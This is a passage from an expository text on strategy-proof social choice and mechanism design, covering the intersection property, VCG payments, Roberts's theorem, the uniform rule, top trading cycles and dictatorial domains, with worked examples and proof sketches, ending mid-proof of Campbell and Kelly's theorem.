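Each voter votes for all the properties of their peak, and a property passes if its supporters form a winning coalition. Nehring and Puppe prove that on sufficiently rich single-peaked domains, every strategy-proof rule that can select every alternative works this way. But the properties that pass may contradict one another. Suppose the only alternatives are *x*, *y* and *z*, and each is the peak of one of three voters. Under majority voting, "not *x*", "not *y*" and "not *z*" each pass by two votes to one, which rules out every alternative.

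The rules that always avoid such contradictions are those that satisfy Nehring and Puppe's version of the intersection property. A set of properties is critical if no alternative has all of them, but removing any one leaves properties that some alternative has together. The intersection property requires that, whenever we pick one winning coalition for each property in a critical set, some voter belongs to every coalition picked.

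The condition is sufficient because any contradictory properties that passed would include a critical set, and the coalitions that voted for its properties would share a voter. That voter's peak would then have every property in the set, which is impossible. The condition is also necessary. If some choice of winning coalitions has no voter in common, every voter is outside at least one of them. Each voter's peak can then be an alternative that lacks the corresponding property but has all the others in the critical set. With these peaks, every property in the set has the support of its whole coalition, so they all pass.

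Under an anonymous rule, a property that needs *m* of *n* votes can pass with up to *n* − *m* voters against it. The intersection property holds exactly when, for every critical set, the values of *n* − *m* for its properties add up to less than *n*.

Suppose a club of nine must admit at least one of three candidates, and every member's ideal set respects this. The club cannot reject all three, so "*x* stays out", "*y* stays out" and "*z* stays out" form a critical set. If all candidates face the same quota, rejection must take at least seven votes. Each rejected candidate then has at most two supporters, and 2 + 2 + 2 is less than nine. If six votes were enough, each could have three supporters, and 3 + 3 + 3 is not less than nine. Three votes are therefore enough for admission, and at least one candidate always gets that many because each of the nine members names at least one.

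The same arithmetic shows that no anonymous rule works on the unrestricted domain with three alternatives and two or more voters. Let "not *x*", "not *y*" and "not *z*" need *a*, *b* and *c* votes to pass. These properties form a critical set, so *a* + *b* + *c* must be at least 2*n* + 1. The property "is *x*" passes with *n* + 1 − *a* votes. Since *x* and *y* cannot both win, *a* + *b* is at most *n* + 1, and the same limit applies to the other two pairs. Adding the three limits gives *a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 3(*n* + 1)/2, which is less than 2*n* + 1 when there are at least two voters.

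Majority voting on every property requires each critical set to have only two members, because any two majorities share a voter, while three may have no voter in common. Nehring and Puppe show that this holds exactly when any three alternatives have a median, meaning an alternative that lies between each pair of them. They call such a structure a median space. Lines, trees and grids are median spaces, and so are the outcomes of a club election without constraints. The outcomes for the club that must admit someone do not form a median space, because the median of "only *x*", "only *y*" and "only *z*" would be the empty set, which the constraint rules out.

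An anonymous, neutral and strategy-proof rule that can select every alternative exists on these domains only if the alternatives form a median space and the number of voters is odd. That rule is majority voting on each property. Outside median spaces, every neutral and strategy-proof rule that can select every alternative is a dictatorship.

Dividing a fixed budget between two public goods is a choice on a line, so median rules work. With three goods, the possible divisions do not form a median space. For the three divisions that each give the whole budget to one good, the median amount for every good is zero, which would leave the money unspent. Nehring and Puppe find that when voters' utilities are additive across the goods, with diminishing returns to each, every strategy-proof rule that can select every division in whole units is dictatorial.

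## Preferences over money, divisible goods and exchange

Economists often know more about people's preferences than how the alternatives are ordered along a line. When a group divides goods, economists usually assume that each person cares only about their own bundle and wants more of every good. When the group can also pay or charge its members, they usually assume that preferences are quasi-linear, meaning that a person's utility is the value they place on the decision plus the money they receive. A new bridge is then worth the same amount of money to someone whether they are rich or poor.

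Someone who cares only about their own bundle is indifferent between all the ways of dividing the rest. If they also want more of everything, their favourite allocation gives them everything. No two people then share a favourite, so a requirement to choose a unanimous favourite never applies, and a dictator takes everything. Arrow's theorem holds on most domains of this kind, but a rule that only has to choose an outcome, rather than rank them all, can sometimes avoid the impossibility.

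### Decisions with payments

Suppose a group wants the alternative with the highest total value to its members, but only the members know their own values. The group can choose the alternative with the highest total reported value and pay each person the sum of everyone else's reported values for it. A person's utility is then their own value for the chosen alternative plus the others' reported values. The rule maximizes this sum when the person reports honestly, so no false report can increase it.

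Such payments would be ruinously expensive. But the group can subtract from each person's payment any amount that does not depend on that person's own report, and incentives stay the same. The usual choice is the highest total value that the others could have had from any alternative. Each person then pays

(the highest total value of any alternative to the others) − (the total value to the others of the alternative chosen).

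Each person pays the loss that their report causes the others, so people who do not affect the decision pay nothing. These are called VCG payments, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves.

Suppose a bridge costs 100, and two residents would each pay half. Resident 1 values the bridge at 90 and resident 2 at 30, so their net values are +40 and −20. The total is positive, so the town builds the bridge. Without resident 1, the town would not have built it, so resident 1 pays a further 20, which is resident 2's loss. Resident 2 does not change the decision, so pays nothing extra. Resident 2 could stop the bridge by claiming a net value of −50, but would then have to pay 40 to avoid a loss of 20.

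The town cannot simply hand the extra 20 to resident 2, who would then claim a net value of −39 and collect 39. Subtracting different amounts does not solve the problem either. Let *h*₁ be the amount subtracted from resident 1's payment, which can depend only on resident 2's report, and let *h*₂ be the amount for resident 2. For the budget to balance, *h*₁ + *h*₂ must equal the total net value when the town builds and zero when it does not. Suppose each net value can be +20 or −20:

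| Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Required sum |
|---|---|---|
| +20 | +20 | *h*₁(+20) + *h*₂(+20) = 40 |
| −20 | −20 | *h*₁(−20) + *h*₂(−20) = 0 |
| +20 | −20 | *h*₁(−20) + *h*₂(+20) = 0 |
| −20 | +20 | *h*₁(+20) + *h*₂(−20) = 0 |

The first two rows add up to 40 and the last two to 0, but both pairs contain the same four numbers.

No other payments avoid this. Moreno and Moscoso (2011), in *Strategy-proof allocation mechanisms for economies with public goods*, credit Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont with proving that only payments of this form make the value-maximizing decision strategy-proof. Two reports that lead to the same decision must bring the same payment, or people would always submit the better-paid one. The payments for two decisions must also differ by the difference in the decisions' total value to the others. Otherwise, someone whose own values almost offset that difference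 would have a reason to lie. So if wasted money counts as a loss, strategy-proofness and efficiency conflict even with quasi-linear preferences. James Schummer's *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency for Small Domains of Preferences over Public Goods* shows that the two properties together imply dictatorship even when two people have linear preferences over one private good and one public good made from it.

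### Roberts's theorem

A group that tolerates an unbalanced budget might still prefer a decision other than the one with the highest total value. In 1979 Kevin Roberts found all the decision rules that some system of payments can make strategy-proof when values are unrestricted. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, describe the result as the counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for quasi-linear preferences. Suppose there are at least three alternatives, a person's value for each can be any real number, and the rule can select every alternative. Then there are weights *w*ᵢ, none negative and not all zero, and a constant *c*(*a*) for each alternative, such that the rule always selects an alternative that maximizes

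Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*a*) + *c*(*a*),

where *v*ᵢ(*a*) is person *i*'s value for *a*.

The constants favor some alternatives over others, and requiring neutrality removes them. The weights let some people count for more than others. If resident 2 has three times the weight of resident 1, the weighted total for the bridge is 40 − 60 = −20, and the town does not build it. Resident 2 then pays a third of resident 1's loss of 40, or 13⅓, which is less than the 20 resident 2 saves. Dictatorship, which puts all the weight on one person, is still possible but is no longer the only option.

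With two alternatives, other rules are available, such as majority voting without payments. Other rules also exist when values are bounded. Mishra and Sen give an example with two people whose values for *a*, *b* and *c* lie between 0 and 1. The alternative with the highest total wins, after a deduction of 1.5 from *a*'s total, except that *c* wins whenever person 1 prefers it to *b* by at least 0.5 and person 2 prefers *b* to *c* by at least 0.5. No weights and constants describe this rule, because the exception can make *c* win even when *b* has the higher total. The rule is still strategy-proof because *a* cannot win when the exception applies, since *b*'s total is then at least 0.5 and *a*'s is below 0.5 after the deduction. That leaves a choice between *b* and *c*, and Roberts's theorem does not apply to two alternatives. Mishra and Sen prove that neutral rules must still maximize a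 weighted total when each person's values can lie anywhere in an open interval.

### Dividing a fixed amount

Money is not always available or appropriate as compensation. In *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, Sprumont (1991) considers partners who must supply a fixed total amount of work and who share the output in proportion to the hours they work. If their preferences over work and output are strictly convex, each partner has an ideal number of hours and single-peaked preferences around it, but these ideals need not add up to the total.

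The uniform rule works as follows when people want more hours than there are:

1. Divide the remaining hours equally among the people who do not yet have a share.
2. If some of them want no more than this equal share, give them what they want and return to step 1.
3. If they all want more, give each of them the equal share.

If people want fewer hours than there are, the rule instead begins with those who want at least the equal share. With 24 hours and four people, it gives:

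| Ideal hours | Hours assigned |
|---|---|
| 3, 5, 10, 12 | 3, 5, 8, 8 |
| 2, 3, 5, 10 | 4½, 4½, 5, 10 |

In the first case, the person who wants 10 hours gets 8. Any report above 8 leaves this unchanged, and any report below 8 brings fewer hours. Under a proportional rule, this person would also get 8, but could get almost 10 by reporting 14.

Sprumont proves that the uniform rule is the only efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof rule. Here, a rule is efficient if nobody gets more than their ideal when people want too many hours in total, and nobody gets less than their ideal when they want too few. Letting people choose their hours in a fixed order, with the last person taking whatever remains, is efficient and strategy-proof but not anonymous.

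Sprumont's proof holds everyone else's report fixed and shows that a person must get their ideal if it lies between two bounds, and otherwise the nearer bound, as in the one-voter case of Moulin's theorem. Anonymity and the fixed total then determine the bounds. Suppose two people divide 10 hours and each wants all 10. Anonymity gives them 5 each. If one person's ideal falls to 7, efficiency means they get at most 7. If they got more than 5, someone who wants 10 would gain by reporting 7. If they got less than 5, someone who wants 7 would gain by reporting 10. So they still get 5. Moulin's phantoms could go anywhere because all the voters shared one outcome, but here any extra hour for one person must come from someone else.

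Absence of envy can replace anonymity in the theorem. Weymark (1999), in *Sprumont's characterization of the uniform rule when all single-peaked preferences are admissible*, shows that the theorem does not require continuous preferences. Joint constraints on the shares are harder to handle. Chen (2026), in *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints*, considers four partners dividing 100 shares in a firm when no two may together hold more than 66. If their ideals are 10, 15, 35 and 40, the division 17, 17, 30 and 36 is efficient, although two partners get more than they want and two get less. Chen proves that, for up to six people, a generalization of the uniform rule is the only efficient, symmetric and strategy-proof rule under any symmetric constraints that define a closed, bounded and convex set of divisions. The question is open for larger groups.

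With several goods, a group can apply the uniform rule to each good separately. The rule is still strategy-proof, but *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (2025) points out that it is no longer efficient. If two people each want more than half of the bread and more than half of the wine, both get half of each. But if one cares mainly about bread and the other about wine, both would gain by trading.

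### Top trading cycles

Trade is easiest to organize when each person owns one indivisible object, such as a house, and wants only one. David Gale proposed a procedure for this case, called top trading cycles, which Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published in 1974. Each person points to the owner of the house they like best, possibly themselves. Following the pointers from any person eventually leads back to someone already visited, so there is at least one cycle. Everyone in a cycle takes the house they are pointing to and leaves. The others repeat this with the remaining houses until everyone has left.

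Suppose four people own houses 1 to 4 respectively:

| Owner | Ranking of the houses | House received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1, 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3, 1, 2, 4 | 2 |

Owners 1 and 3 point to each other and swap in the first round. Owners 2 and 4 swap in the second.

Nobody can gain by lying. Your report cannot break the cycles that remove houses before your turn. If you could get a house by a false report, a chain of pointers leads from its owner to you. That chain stays in place until you leave, so the house will still be there if you wait.

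The procedure is also Pareto efficient and individually rational, which means that nobody ends up with a house they like less than their own. Jinpeng Ma proved in 1994 that no other rule has all three properties when people may rank the houses in any order. According to *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2025), top trading cycles and deferred acceptance, another matching procedure, are now used for assigning school seats, allocating social housing and organizing kidney exchange.

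Restricting preferences further can admit other rules. Suppose houses *a*, *b* and *c* stand in that order along a street, and preferences are single-peaked along it. The owners of *a* and *b* have the ordering *cba*, and the owner of *c* has *abc*. Under top trading cycles, the owners of *a* and *c* swap. Another rule differs only at this profile, where it gives *b* to the owner of *a*, *c* to the owner of *b* and *a* to the owner of *c*. It is also efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof. The owner of *a* would prefer *c*, but can only switch to orderings with *a* or *b* on top, and would then receive *a* or *b*. On the unrestricted domain, the three properties rule out this assignment. The owner of *a* could report *cab* and the owner of *c* could report *acb*, and individual rationality and efficiency would then force these two to swap. If they returned to their honest reports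 one at a time, strategy-proofness would preserve the swap.

Goel and Tamura (2025), in *TTC Domains*, show that Ma's theorem holds on a domain exactly when, within every set of houses, any two that can each be ranked first can also take the top two places in either order. Single-dipped domains meet this condition, but single-peaked ones do not. Ma's theorem can also fail if some houses are identical, because nobody can report a preference between identical houses. Klaus (2026), in *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses*, constructs a rule that differs from top trading cycles but has the same properties, for five people and two types of house.

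### Trading divisible goods

With divisible goods, strategy-proofness conflicts with efficiency. Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that, for two people and two goods, no strategy-proof rule is both efficient and individually rational if all the usual preferences are allowed.

To see why, suppose person 1 owns 10 apples and person 2 owns 10 loaves, and each person's utility is the number of apples they get times the number of loaves. At an efficient allocation, each person has as many apples as loaves. The competitive market outcome, for example, gives each person five of both. Now suppose person 1 claims that an apple is always worth exactly two loaves. Efficiency then requires person 2 to end up with twice as many loaves as apples. Individual rationality requires person 1's bundle to be worth at least 20 loaves on the reported terms. Together these conditions give person 1 at least 7.5 apples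 and 5 loaves, for a true utility of at least 37.5.

An honest report must do at least as well, so person 1 must get more than six of each good when both are honest. But person 2 can make the matching claim about loaves, so person 2 must also get more than six of each. This is impossible because there are only ten of each good.

Shigehiro Serizawa extended Hurwicz's theorem to any number of people and goods in 2002. Dropping the individual rationality requirement helps little. Lin Zhou showed that with two people, as *Toward general impossibility theorems in pure exchange economies* (2002) recounts, every efficient and strategy-proof rule is dictatorial. With three people, a rule could let the third person's report decide which of the other two gets everything. The third person always gets nothing and so has no reason to lie. This rule is efficient, strategy-proof and technically not dictatorial,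 but it is unattractive. Bossert and Weymark cite a result that no efficient and strategy-proof rule can guarantee everyone more than some fixed minimal bundle.

The alternative is to give up efficiency. Suppose the two traders fix a price of one loaf per apple in advance. Each says how much they want to trade, and they trade the smaller of the two amounts. With convex preferences, each trader has single-peaked preferences over the amount traded at a fixed price, so neither gains by lying. (Sprumont notes that the uniform rule first arose in this setting, as a way to ration traders when supply and demand at a fixed price do not match.)

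But the fixed price may prevent trades that would benefit both people. If person 1 would rather keep most of the apples and sells only two, person 2 is left with two apples and eight loaves and would give up to four loaves per apple for a little more. Person 1 might well accept two loaves per apple. The traders cannot let the price respond to this, because person 1 would then pretend to be reluctant to sell.

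In *Strategy-Proof Exchange*, Jackson and Barbera (1995) found that strategy-proof trade must take place in a finite number of proportions set in advance. Their results assume other conditions too, such as non-bossiness when there are more than two traders. With two people and two goods there are only two proportions, much like separate prices for buying and selling. More proportions are possible with more traders, but the rules remain inefficient even in very large economies, because strategy-proofness forbids even the tiny gains that one trader might make by lying to shift a competitive price.

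Fixing a price does not reduce efficiency if technology already determines that price. Moreno and Moscoso have an example in which three people start with three units of one good and can convert it one for one into another. In a simplified version, letting each person pick their favourite bundle that can be made from one unit is strategy-proof, efficient and fair.

### Public goods and convex preferences

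Zhou (1991), in *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods*, considers economies where everyone consumes the same bundle of public goods. He proves that if all continuous and convex preferences are admissible, every strategy-proof rule whose range does not lie on a line is dictatorial. Preferences are convex if, whenever two bundles are at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of the two. On a line, the middle one of three points is a mixture of the outer two, so it cannot be worse than both. This is why median rules can be strategy-proof when there is a single public good.

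Convexity restricts only how people rank mixtures, and in many two-dimensional sets of bundles, none is a mixture of the others. For example, no corner of a rectangle is a mixture of the other three, so convex preferences can rank the four corners in all 24 orders. If a rule chooses only among the corners, preferences over its options are therefore unrestricted, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Separable preferences allow just eight of these orders, which is why the town could vote separately on the library and the pool. If the range also includes points inside the rectangle, convexity excludes some orderings, but Zhou shows that enough remain for the impossibility to hold.

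If people always want more of each public good, a unanimous and strategy-proof rule can be non-dictatorial in one case. Moreno and Moscoso (2001), in *A Gibbad-Satterthwaite Theorem for Public Good Economies*, consider two public goods whose feasible combinations form a quarter of a disc. Any mixture of two points on the curved edge lies inside the disc, and some point on the edge between them offers more of both goods. Preferences along the edge are therefore single-peaked, and the town can choose the median of the voters' favourite points. With three or more public goods and a fixed budget, there is no such curve, and every unanimous and strategy-proof rule is again dictatorial.

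In their 2011 paper, Moreno and Moscoso show that Zhou's conclusion still holds when the outcome also includes private goods such as money, provided that people can have too much of a public good. The theorem does not apply to VCG payments because they rely on quasi-linear preferences, which are separable. VCG payments work only if the value people place on a bridge does not depend on how much money they have left after paying for it.

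## Restricted domains on which only dictatorship remains

Zhou found that the impossibility still holds when preferences over public goods must be convex, even though convexity excludes many orderings. A domain is dictatorial if every unanimous and strategy-proof rule on it is a dictatorship. With ten alternatives, just 20 of the more than 3.6 million orderings can form a dictatorial domain, whereas the 512 single-peaked orderings allow all of Moulin's median rules. Whether a domain is dictatorial therefore depends less on how many orderings it contains than on which pairs of alternatives can be ranked first and second.

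### Linked domains

In *Dictatorial Domains*, a 1999 working paper published in 2003, Aswal, Chatterji and Sen call two alternatives connected if one admissible ordering ranks them first and second and another ranks them second and first. They call a domain linked if we can list the alternatives so that the first two are connected and each later one is connected to at least two before it. They prove that every linked domain with at least three alternatives is dictatorial.

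The smallest linked domains they construct connect the first two alternatives to each other and every other alternative to both of them. With four alternatives, this takes five connections and ten of the 24 orderings:

| Connected pair | Orderings |
|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | *abcd*, *bacd* |
| *a* and *c* | *acbd*, *cabd* |
| *b* and *c* | *bcad*, *cbad* |
| *a* and *d* | *adbc*, *dabc* |
| *b* and *d* | *bdac*, *dbac* |

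The third and fourth places do not matter, so the last two letters of any ordering could be swapped. With *m* alternatives, the construction needs 2*m* − 3 connections and therefore 4*m* − 6 orderings. For ten alternatives, that is 34 of the 3,628,800 possible orderings.

Single-peaked domains are not linked. If a voter's peak is *x*, their second choice must be next to *x* on the axis, so only neighbours are connected, and no three alternatives are all neighbours of one another. Separable preferences over club members also fail the condition, because two sets of candidates are connected only if they differ by one candidate, and no three sets all differ from one another by exactly one.

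### Why linked domains are dictatorial

The proof first reduces the problem to two voters. Suppose that every unanimous and strategy-proof rule for two voters is dictatorial and that the domain is minimally rich, so that any alternative can be a peak. Take a unanimous and strategy-proof rule for more than two voters, and let everyone except voter *i* submit the same ballot. The resulting two-voter rule is still unanimous, and it is strategy-proof by the argument that let each camp count as one voter in the proof for single-dipped preferences. So either voter *i* or the bloc of other voters dictates the two-voter rule.

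If voter *i* dictates when the others vote as a bloc, voter *i* also dictates when they disagree. Otherwise, some set of ballots would produce an alternative *b* that is not voter *i*'s peak. If the other voters then switch, one at a time, to ballots with *b* on top, the outcome stays *b*. This contradicts the assumption that voter *i* wins against a united bloc.

If the bloc dictates, then for any fixed ballot of voter *i*, the others face a unanimous and strategy-proof rule with one fewer voter, so by induction one of them dictates. This dictator must be the same person whatever voter *i* reports. If voter *j* dictated after one ballot and voter *k* after another, voter *i* could choose between their peaks and would sometimes gain by lying.

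Unlike Kalai and Muller's reduction to two voters, this one applies to rules that make a single choice.

With two voters, each ballot of voter 2 determines an option set for voter 1, the set of alternatives that voter 1 can obtain by some report. It always includes voter 2's peak, because voter 1 can rank the same alternative first. Under a strategy-proof rule, voter 1 gets their favourite alternative in the set. Voter 1 is therefore a dictator if the set always contains every alternative, and voter 2 is a dictator if it always contains only voter 2's peak.

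Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the first three alternatives on the list, and write *ab*… for an admissible ordering that begins with *a* and *b*.

1. Any two ballots of voter 2 with the same peak, say *a*, leave voter 1 the same options among *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose *b* were an option after one ballot but not after the other. If voter 1 reported *ba*…, the outcome would be *b* after the first ballot and *a* after the second. If the first ballot were honest, voter 2 would gain by submitting the second.
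2. If voter 2's peak is *a*, voter 1 can obtain either all three alternatives or only *a*. Suppose voter 1 could obtain *c* but not *b*. By step 1, we can assume that voter 2's ordering is *ab*…. If voter 1 reported *bc*…, the outcome would be *c*, and voter 2 would gain by ranking *b* first, because *b* would then be on top of both ballots.
3. The answer is the same for all three peaks. Suppose voter 1 could obtain only *a* when voter 2's peak is *a*, but all three when it is *b*. If voter 1 reported *ca*… and voter 2's ordering were *ba*…, voter 2 would get *c* by voting honestly and *a* by ranking *a* first.
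4. These steps also hold with the voters exchanged, and exactly one of the two voters can obtain all three alternatives. To see this, let voter 1 report *ab*… and voter 2 report *ba*…. If both could obtain all three, the outcome would have to be both *a* and *b*. If neither could, voter 1 would have to accept *b* and voter 2 would have to accept *a*, which is the same contradiction.

Suppose voter 1 can obtain all three. The proof adds the other alternatives in the order of the list. Let *S* be the set of alternatives added so far, and assume voter 1 can obtain anything in *S* whenever voter 2's peak is in *S*. The next alternative, *d*, is connected to two members of *S*, say *x* and *y*.

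5. If voter 2's peak is *y*, voter 1 can obtain *d*. As in step 1, this is true after all ballots with that peak or after none, so we can assume that voter 2's ordering is *yd*…. If *d* were not an option, a report of *dx*… by voter 1 would lead to *x*, and voter 2 would gain by ranking *d* first. The same argument works if the peak is *x*.
6. If voter 2's peak is any other member of *S*, voter 1 can still obtain *d*. Suppose some such ballot prevented it. If voter 1 reported *dy*… and voter 2's true peak were *y*, voter 2 could submit that ballot and get *y* instead of *d*.
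7. If voter 2's peak is *d*, voter 1 can obtain *x* and *y*. Suppose some such ballot excluded *y*. If voter 1 reported *yd*…, this ballot would lead to *d*. But if voter 2's true ordering were *xd*…, an honest vote would lead to *y*, so voter 2 would gain by submitting the other ballot. The same argument works for *x*.
8. If voter 2's peak is *d*, voter 1 can also obtain the rest of *S*. Suppose some such ballot allowed *r* but excluded *s*, where *r* and *s* are connected members of *S*. If voter 1 reported *sr*… and voter 2's true peak were *r*, voter 2 would get *s* by voting honestly and *r* by submitting that ballot. The options therefore spread from *y* along the connections to every member of *S*.

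Once every alternative is in *S*, voter 1 can obtain anything whatever voter 2 reports, so voter 1 is a dictator.

### Committee elections with infeasible outcomes

Without constraints, a club can elect members by voting on each candidate separately. Aswal and colleagues show that ruling out a single outcome can make this impossible.

Suppose there are three candidates, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the club must admit at least one. Members still have separable preferences over all eight sets, including the empty one. A member who would most like to admit nobody may rank the three single candidates next, in any order. Since the empty set is infeasible, any two single candidates can take the top two places among the feasible outcomes, in either order, so *x*, *y* and *z* are all connected to one another. Each pair is connected to both of its members, and the set of all three is connected to each pair.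 Listing the single candidates first, then the pairs and finally the full set shows that the domain is linked, so any strategy-proof rule under which every feasible set can win is dictatorial.

The same is true with two or more candidates when exactly one outcome is infeasible, whichever one it is. It is also true with three or more candidates when the club must admit between a minimum and a maximum number of them, as long as these limits rule out at least one outcome.

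The club of nine in Nehring and Puppe's framework faced the same constraint and could elect any candidate with three votes, but every member's ideal outcome was feasible. A member who would rather admit nobody has to name someone and does best to name a candidate who will get in anyway, so the right ballot depends on how the others vote.

### Circular domains

A domain can be dictatorial without being linked. In *Circular domains*, Sato (2010) arranges the alternatives in a circle. For each alternative *x*, a circular domain contains an ordering that ranks *x* first, the next alternative on the circle second and the previous one last. It also contains an ordering that ranks *x* first, the previous alternative second and the next one last. A minimal circular domain therefore has 2*m* orderings.

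With four or more alternatives, the required orderings connect only neighbours on the circle, so there may be no three alternatives all connected to one another. Dictatorship follows because some voters rank a neighbour of their peak last, as shown by an argument based on a proof in *Further Results on Dictatorial Domains* (Pramanik 2014).

It is again enough to consider two voters. Suppose *a* and *b* are neighbours, voter 1 reports *ab*… and voter 2 reports *ba*…. The outcome must be *a* or *b*, because voter 1 could obtain *b* by also ranking it first, and prefers *b* to everything except *a*. Suppose the outcome is *a*. It stays *a* if voter 2 submits another ballot with *b* on top. The outcome must still be *a* or *b* for the same reason, and if the new ballot led to *b*, voter 2 would have had a reason to submit it before. The outcome also stays *a* if voter 1 submits another ballot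 with *a* on top, since otherwise a voter with that ordering would report *ab*… instead.

Voter 1 then controls *a*, meaning that voter 1 gets *a* whenever *a* is their peak. If some ballot of voter 2 could prevent this, a voter 2 who ranks *b* first and *a* last would submit it. If the original outcome is *b* instead, the same reasoning shows that voter 2 controls *b*. So for any two neighbours, either voter 1 controls the first or voter 2 controls the second.

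The two voters cannot control different alternatives, because if each ranked their own alternative first, both alternatives would have to win. Suppose voter 1 fails to control some alternative. Then voter 2 controls both of its neighbours, so voter 1 controls nothing. Voter 2 therefore controls the neighbours of every alternative, and hence every alternative.

The position of the worst alternative is essential here. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* stand for building nothing, only a library, both a library and a pool, and only a pool. Separable preferences connect these outcomes in the same ring as a circular domain, and both domains have eight orderings:

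| First choice | Circular domain | Separable preferences |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *abcd*, *adcb* | *abdc*, *adbc* |
| *b* | *badc*, *bcda* | *bacd*, *bcad* |
| *c* | *cbad*, *cdab* | *cbda*, *cdba* |
| *d* | *dabc*, *dcba* | *dacb*, *dcab* |

Separate votes on the library and the pool are strategy-proof under separable preferences, where the worst outcome is always opposite the peak. On the circular domain, the worst outcome is next to the peak, and only dictatorships are unanimous and strategy-proof. Aswal and colleagues prove that if the connections among four alternatives form a ring, non-dictatorial rules with both properties exist if and only if some alternative x has an opposite y that is ranked last whenever x is first and third whenever x is second.

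Achuthankutty and Roy (2017), in *Dictatorship on Top-circular Domains*, look for conditions that make longer rings dictatorial. One sufficient condition is that the domain contains an ordering that lists the alternatives once around the ring, together with its reverse. This explains why mixing single-peaked and single-dipped preferences leads to dictatorship. Such a mix arises when a town is choosing where along a road to put a shopping mall and does not know whether residents want it near them or far away. Single-peaked preferences connect neighbouring locations, and single-dipped preferences connect the two ends of the road, which closes the ring. The domain also contains the west-to-east ordering and its reverse, as the condition requires.

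A minimally rich dictatorial domain must have at least 2*m* orderings. Aswal and colleagues show that a non-dictatorial rule exists if some alternative has the same runner-up in every ordering that ranks it first, so each alternative must be ranked first in at least two orderings. Sato proves that removing any ordering from a minimal circular domain allows a group strategy-proof rule in which every voter has some influence.

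A dictatorial domain can reach the minimum even if one of its alternatives has no connections. The 1999 working paper claims that on any dictatorial domain with four alternatives, each alternative is connected to at least two others. Pramanik's domain *abdc*, *acdb*, *badc*, *bcda*, *cabd*, *cbad*, *dabc*, *dbac* is a counterexample. It is dictatorial, but *d* never comes second and so is connected to nothing. A weaker relation replaces the missing connection between *a* and *d*. Voters who rank *a* first may place *b* above or below *d*, and voters who rank *d* first may place *b* above or below *a*. Pramanik proves that linked domains remain dictatorial when this relation replaces ordinary connections.

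Pramanik also considers a town that must put a hospital at a central hub or in one of several residential areas around it. Some residents rank their own area and the hub first and second, in either order. Others rank one of the two first and the other last, because they dislike congestion near home or prefer any residential site to the hub. These preferences alone make the domain dictatorial, even if no two residential areas are connected.

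### When voters can tell only small lies

People may be unable or unwilling to report preferences that are very different from their own. A rule is locally strategy-proof if no voter can gain by reporting an admissible ordering that differs from the true one only by swapping two adjacent alternatives.

Local strategy-proofness does not always imply full strategy-proofness. A big lie is a series of small ones, but the local property only ensures that each small lie brings no gain under the ordering from which it starts. After the first swap, that is no longer the voter's true ordering. On the circular domain in the table above, no two orderings are a single swap apart, so every rule is locally strategy-proof, including anonymous and unanimous ones. Only dictatorships are unanimous and fully strategy-proof on this domain.

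Panda and colleagues note that the two properties coincide on many important domains. For unanimous rules, a condition that Sato introduced in 2013 is sufficient for this. It requires that, for any two admissible orderings and any pair of alternatives, a path of single swaps connects the orderings, stays inside the domain and reverses the pair at most once. The single-peaked domain with four alternatives satisfies this condition.

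Panda and colleagues ask when even local strategy-proofness leads to dictatorship. The cluster of an admissible ordering consists of that ordering and all others that single swaps can reach without leaving the domain or changing the peak. A domain is connected with distinct neighbours if single swaps link all its orderings and every cluster is one swap away from orderings with at least two different new peaks. The single-peaked domain fails this test because the cluster of *abcd* contains only that ordering, and the only swap available within the domain leads to *bacd*.

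They prove that if local strategy-proofness and unanimity imply dictatorship on a minimally rich domain, then the domain has this property. If single swaps do not link all the orderings, let voter 1's favourite win when voter 1's ballot belongs to one linked part of the domain, and let voter 2's favourite win otherwise. Voter 1 cannot change who decides by a single swap. If instead a cluster with peak *a* leads only to orderings with peak *b*, let voter 2 choose between *a* and *b* when voter 1's ballot is in that cluster, and let voter 1's favourite win otherwise. Voter 1 may then get *b* instead of *a*, but no single swap can help, because any swap out of the cluster makes *b* win.

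Panda and colleagues can prove the converse only on domains where every unanimous and locally strategy-proof rule is tops-only. They conjecture that all domains that are connected with distinct neighbours meet this requirement, but the question remains open. If they are right, being connected with distinct neighbours is both necessary and sufficient. They don't need this assumption for full strategy-proofness, where they prove that every minimally rich domain that is connected with distinct neighbours is dictatorial.

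Sato's condition is not necessary for local and full strategy-proofness to coincide. Panda and colleagues construct a domain of 13 orderings of four alternatives that violates the condition, yet every unanimous and locally strategy-proof rule on this domain is dictatorial and therefore fully strategy-proof.

### Campbell and Kelly's theorem on non-Paretian profiles

All these theorems concern product domains and rely on profiles where all voters rank one alternative above another. The non-Paretian domain excludes such profiles and is not a product. Campbell and Kelly reach the same conclusion there, as long as there are at least three voters and the rule has at least three alternatives in its range. (With two voters, nobody can change a ballot without leaving the domain.)

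With three voters and three alternatives, 102 of the 216 profiles belong to the domain. With ten voters, more than 99% do.

Still, even showing that the outcome depends only on how voters rank the alternatives in the range takes some care. Suppose only *a* and *b* are in the range, and compare these two profiles:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | *cab* | *abc* | *bac* |
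| Second profile | *abc* | *cab* | *bac* |

Each voter ranks *a* and *b* the same way in both profiles. If voter 1 changes ballots first, everyone ranks *a* above *c*, which takes the profile outside the domain. If voter 2 changes first, both steps stay inside the domain. Campbell and Kelly prove that a suitable path always exists, though it may have to move an alternative through the ballots gradually.

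For three voters and three alternatives, they begin with a majority cycle. Suppose the ballots are *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, and *a* wins. They show that *c* can then never win at any profile where voter 1 prefers *a* to *c*. When voter 1 reports *abc*, this takes three steps:

1. Voter 2 switches from *bca* to *cba*. The outcome is still *a*, because *a* was voter 2's last choice and any change would have been a successful manipulation.
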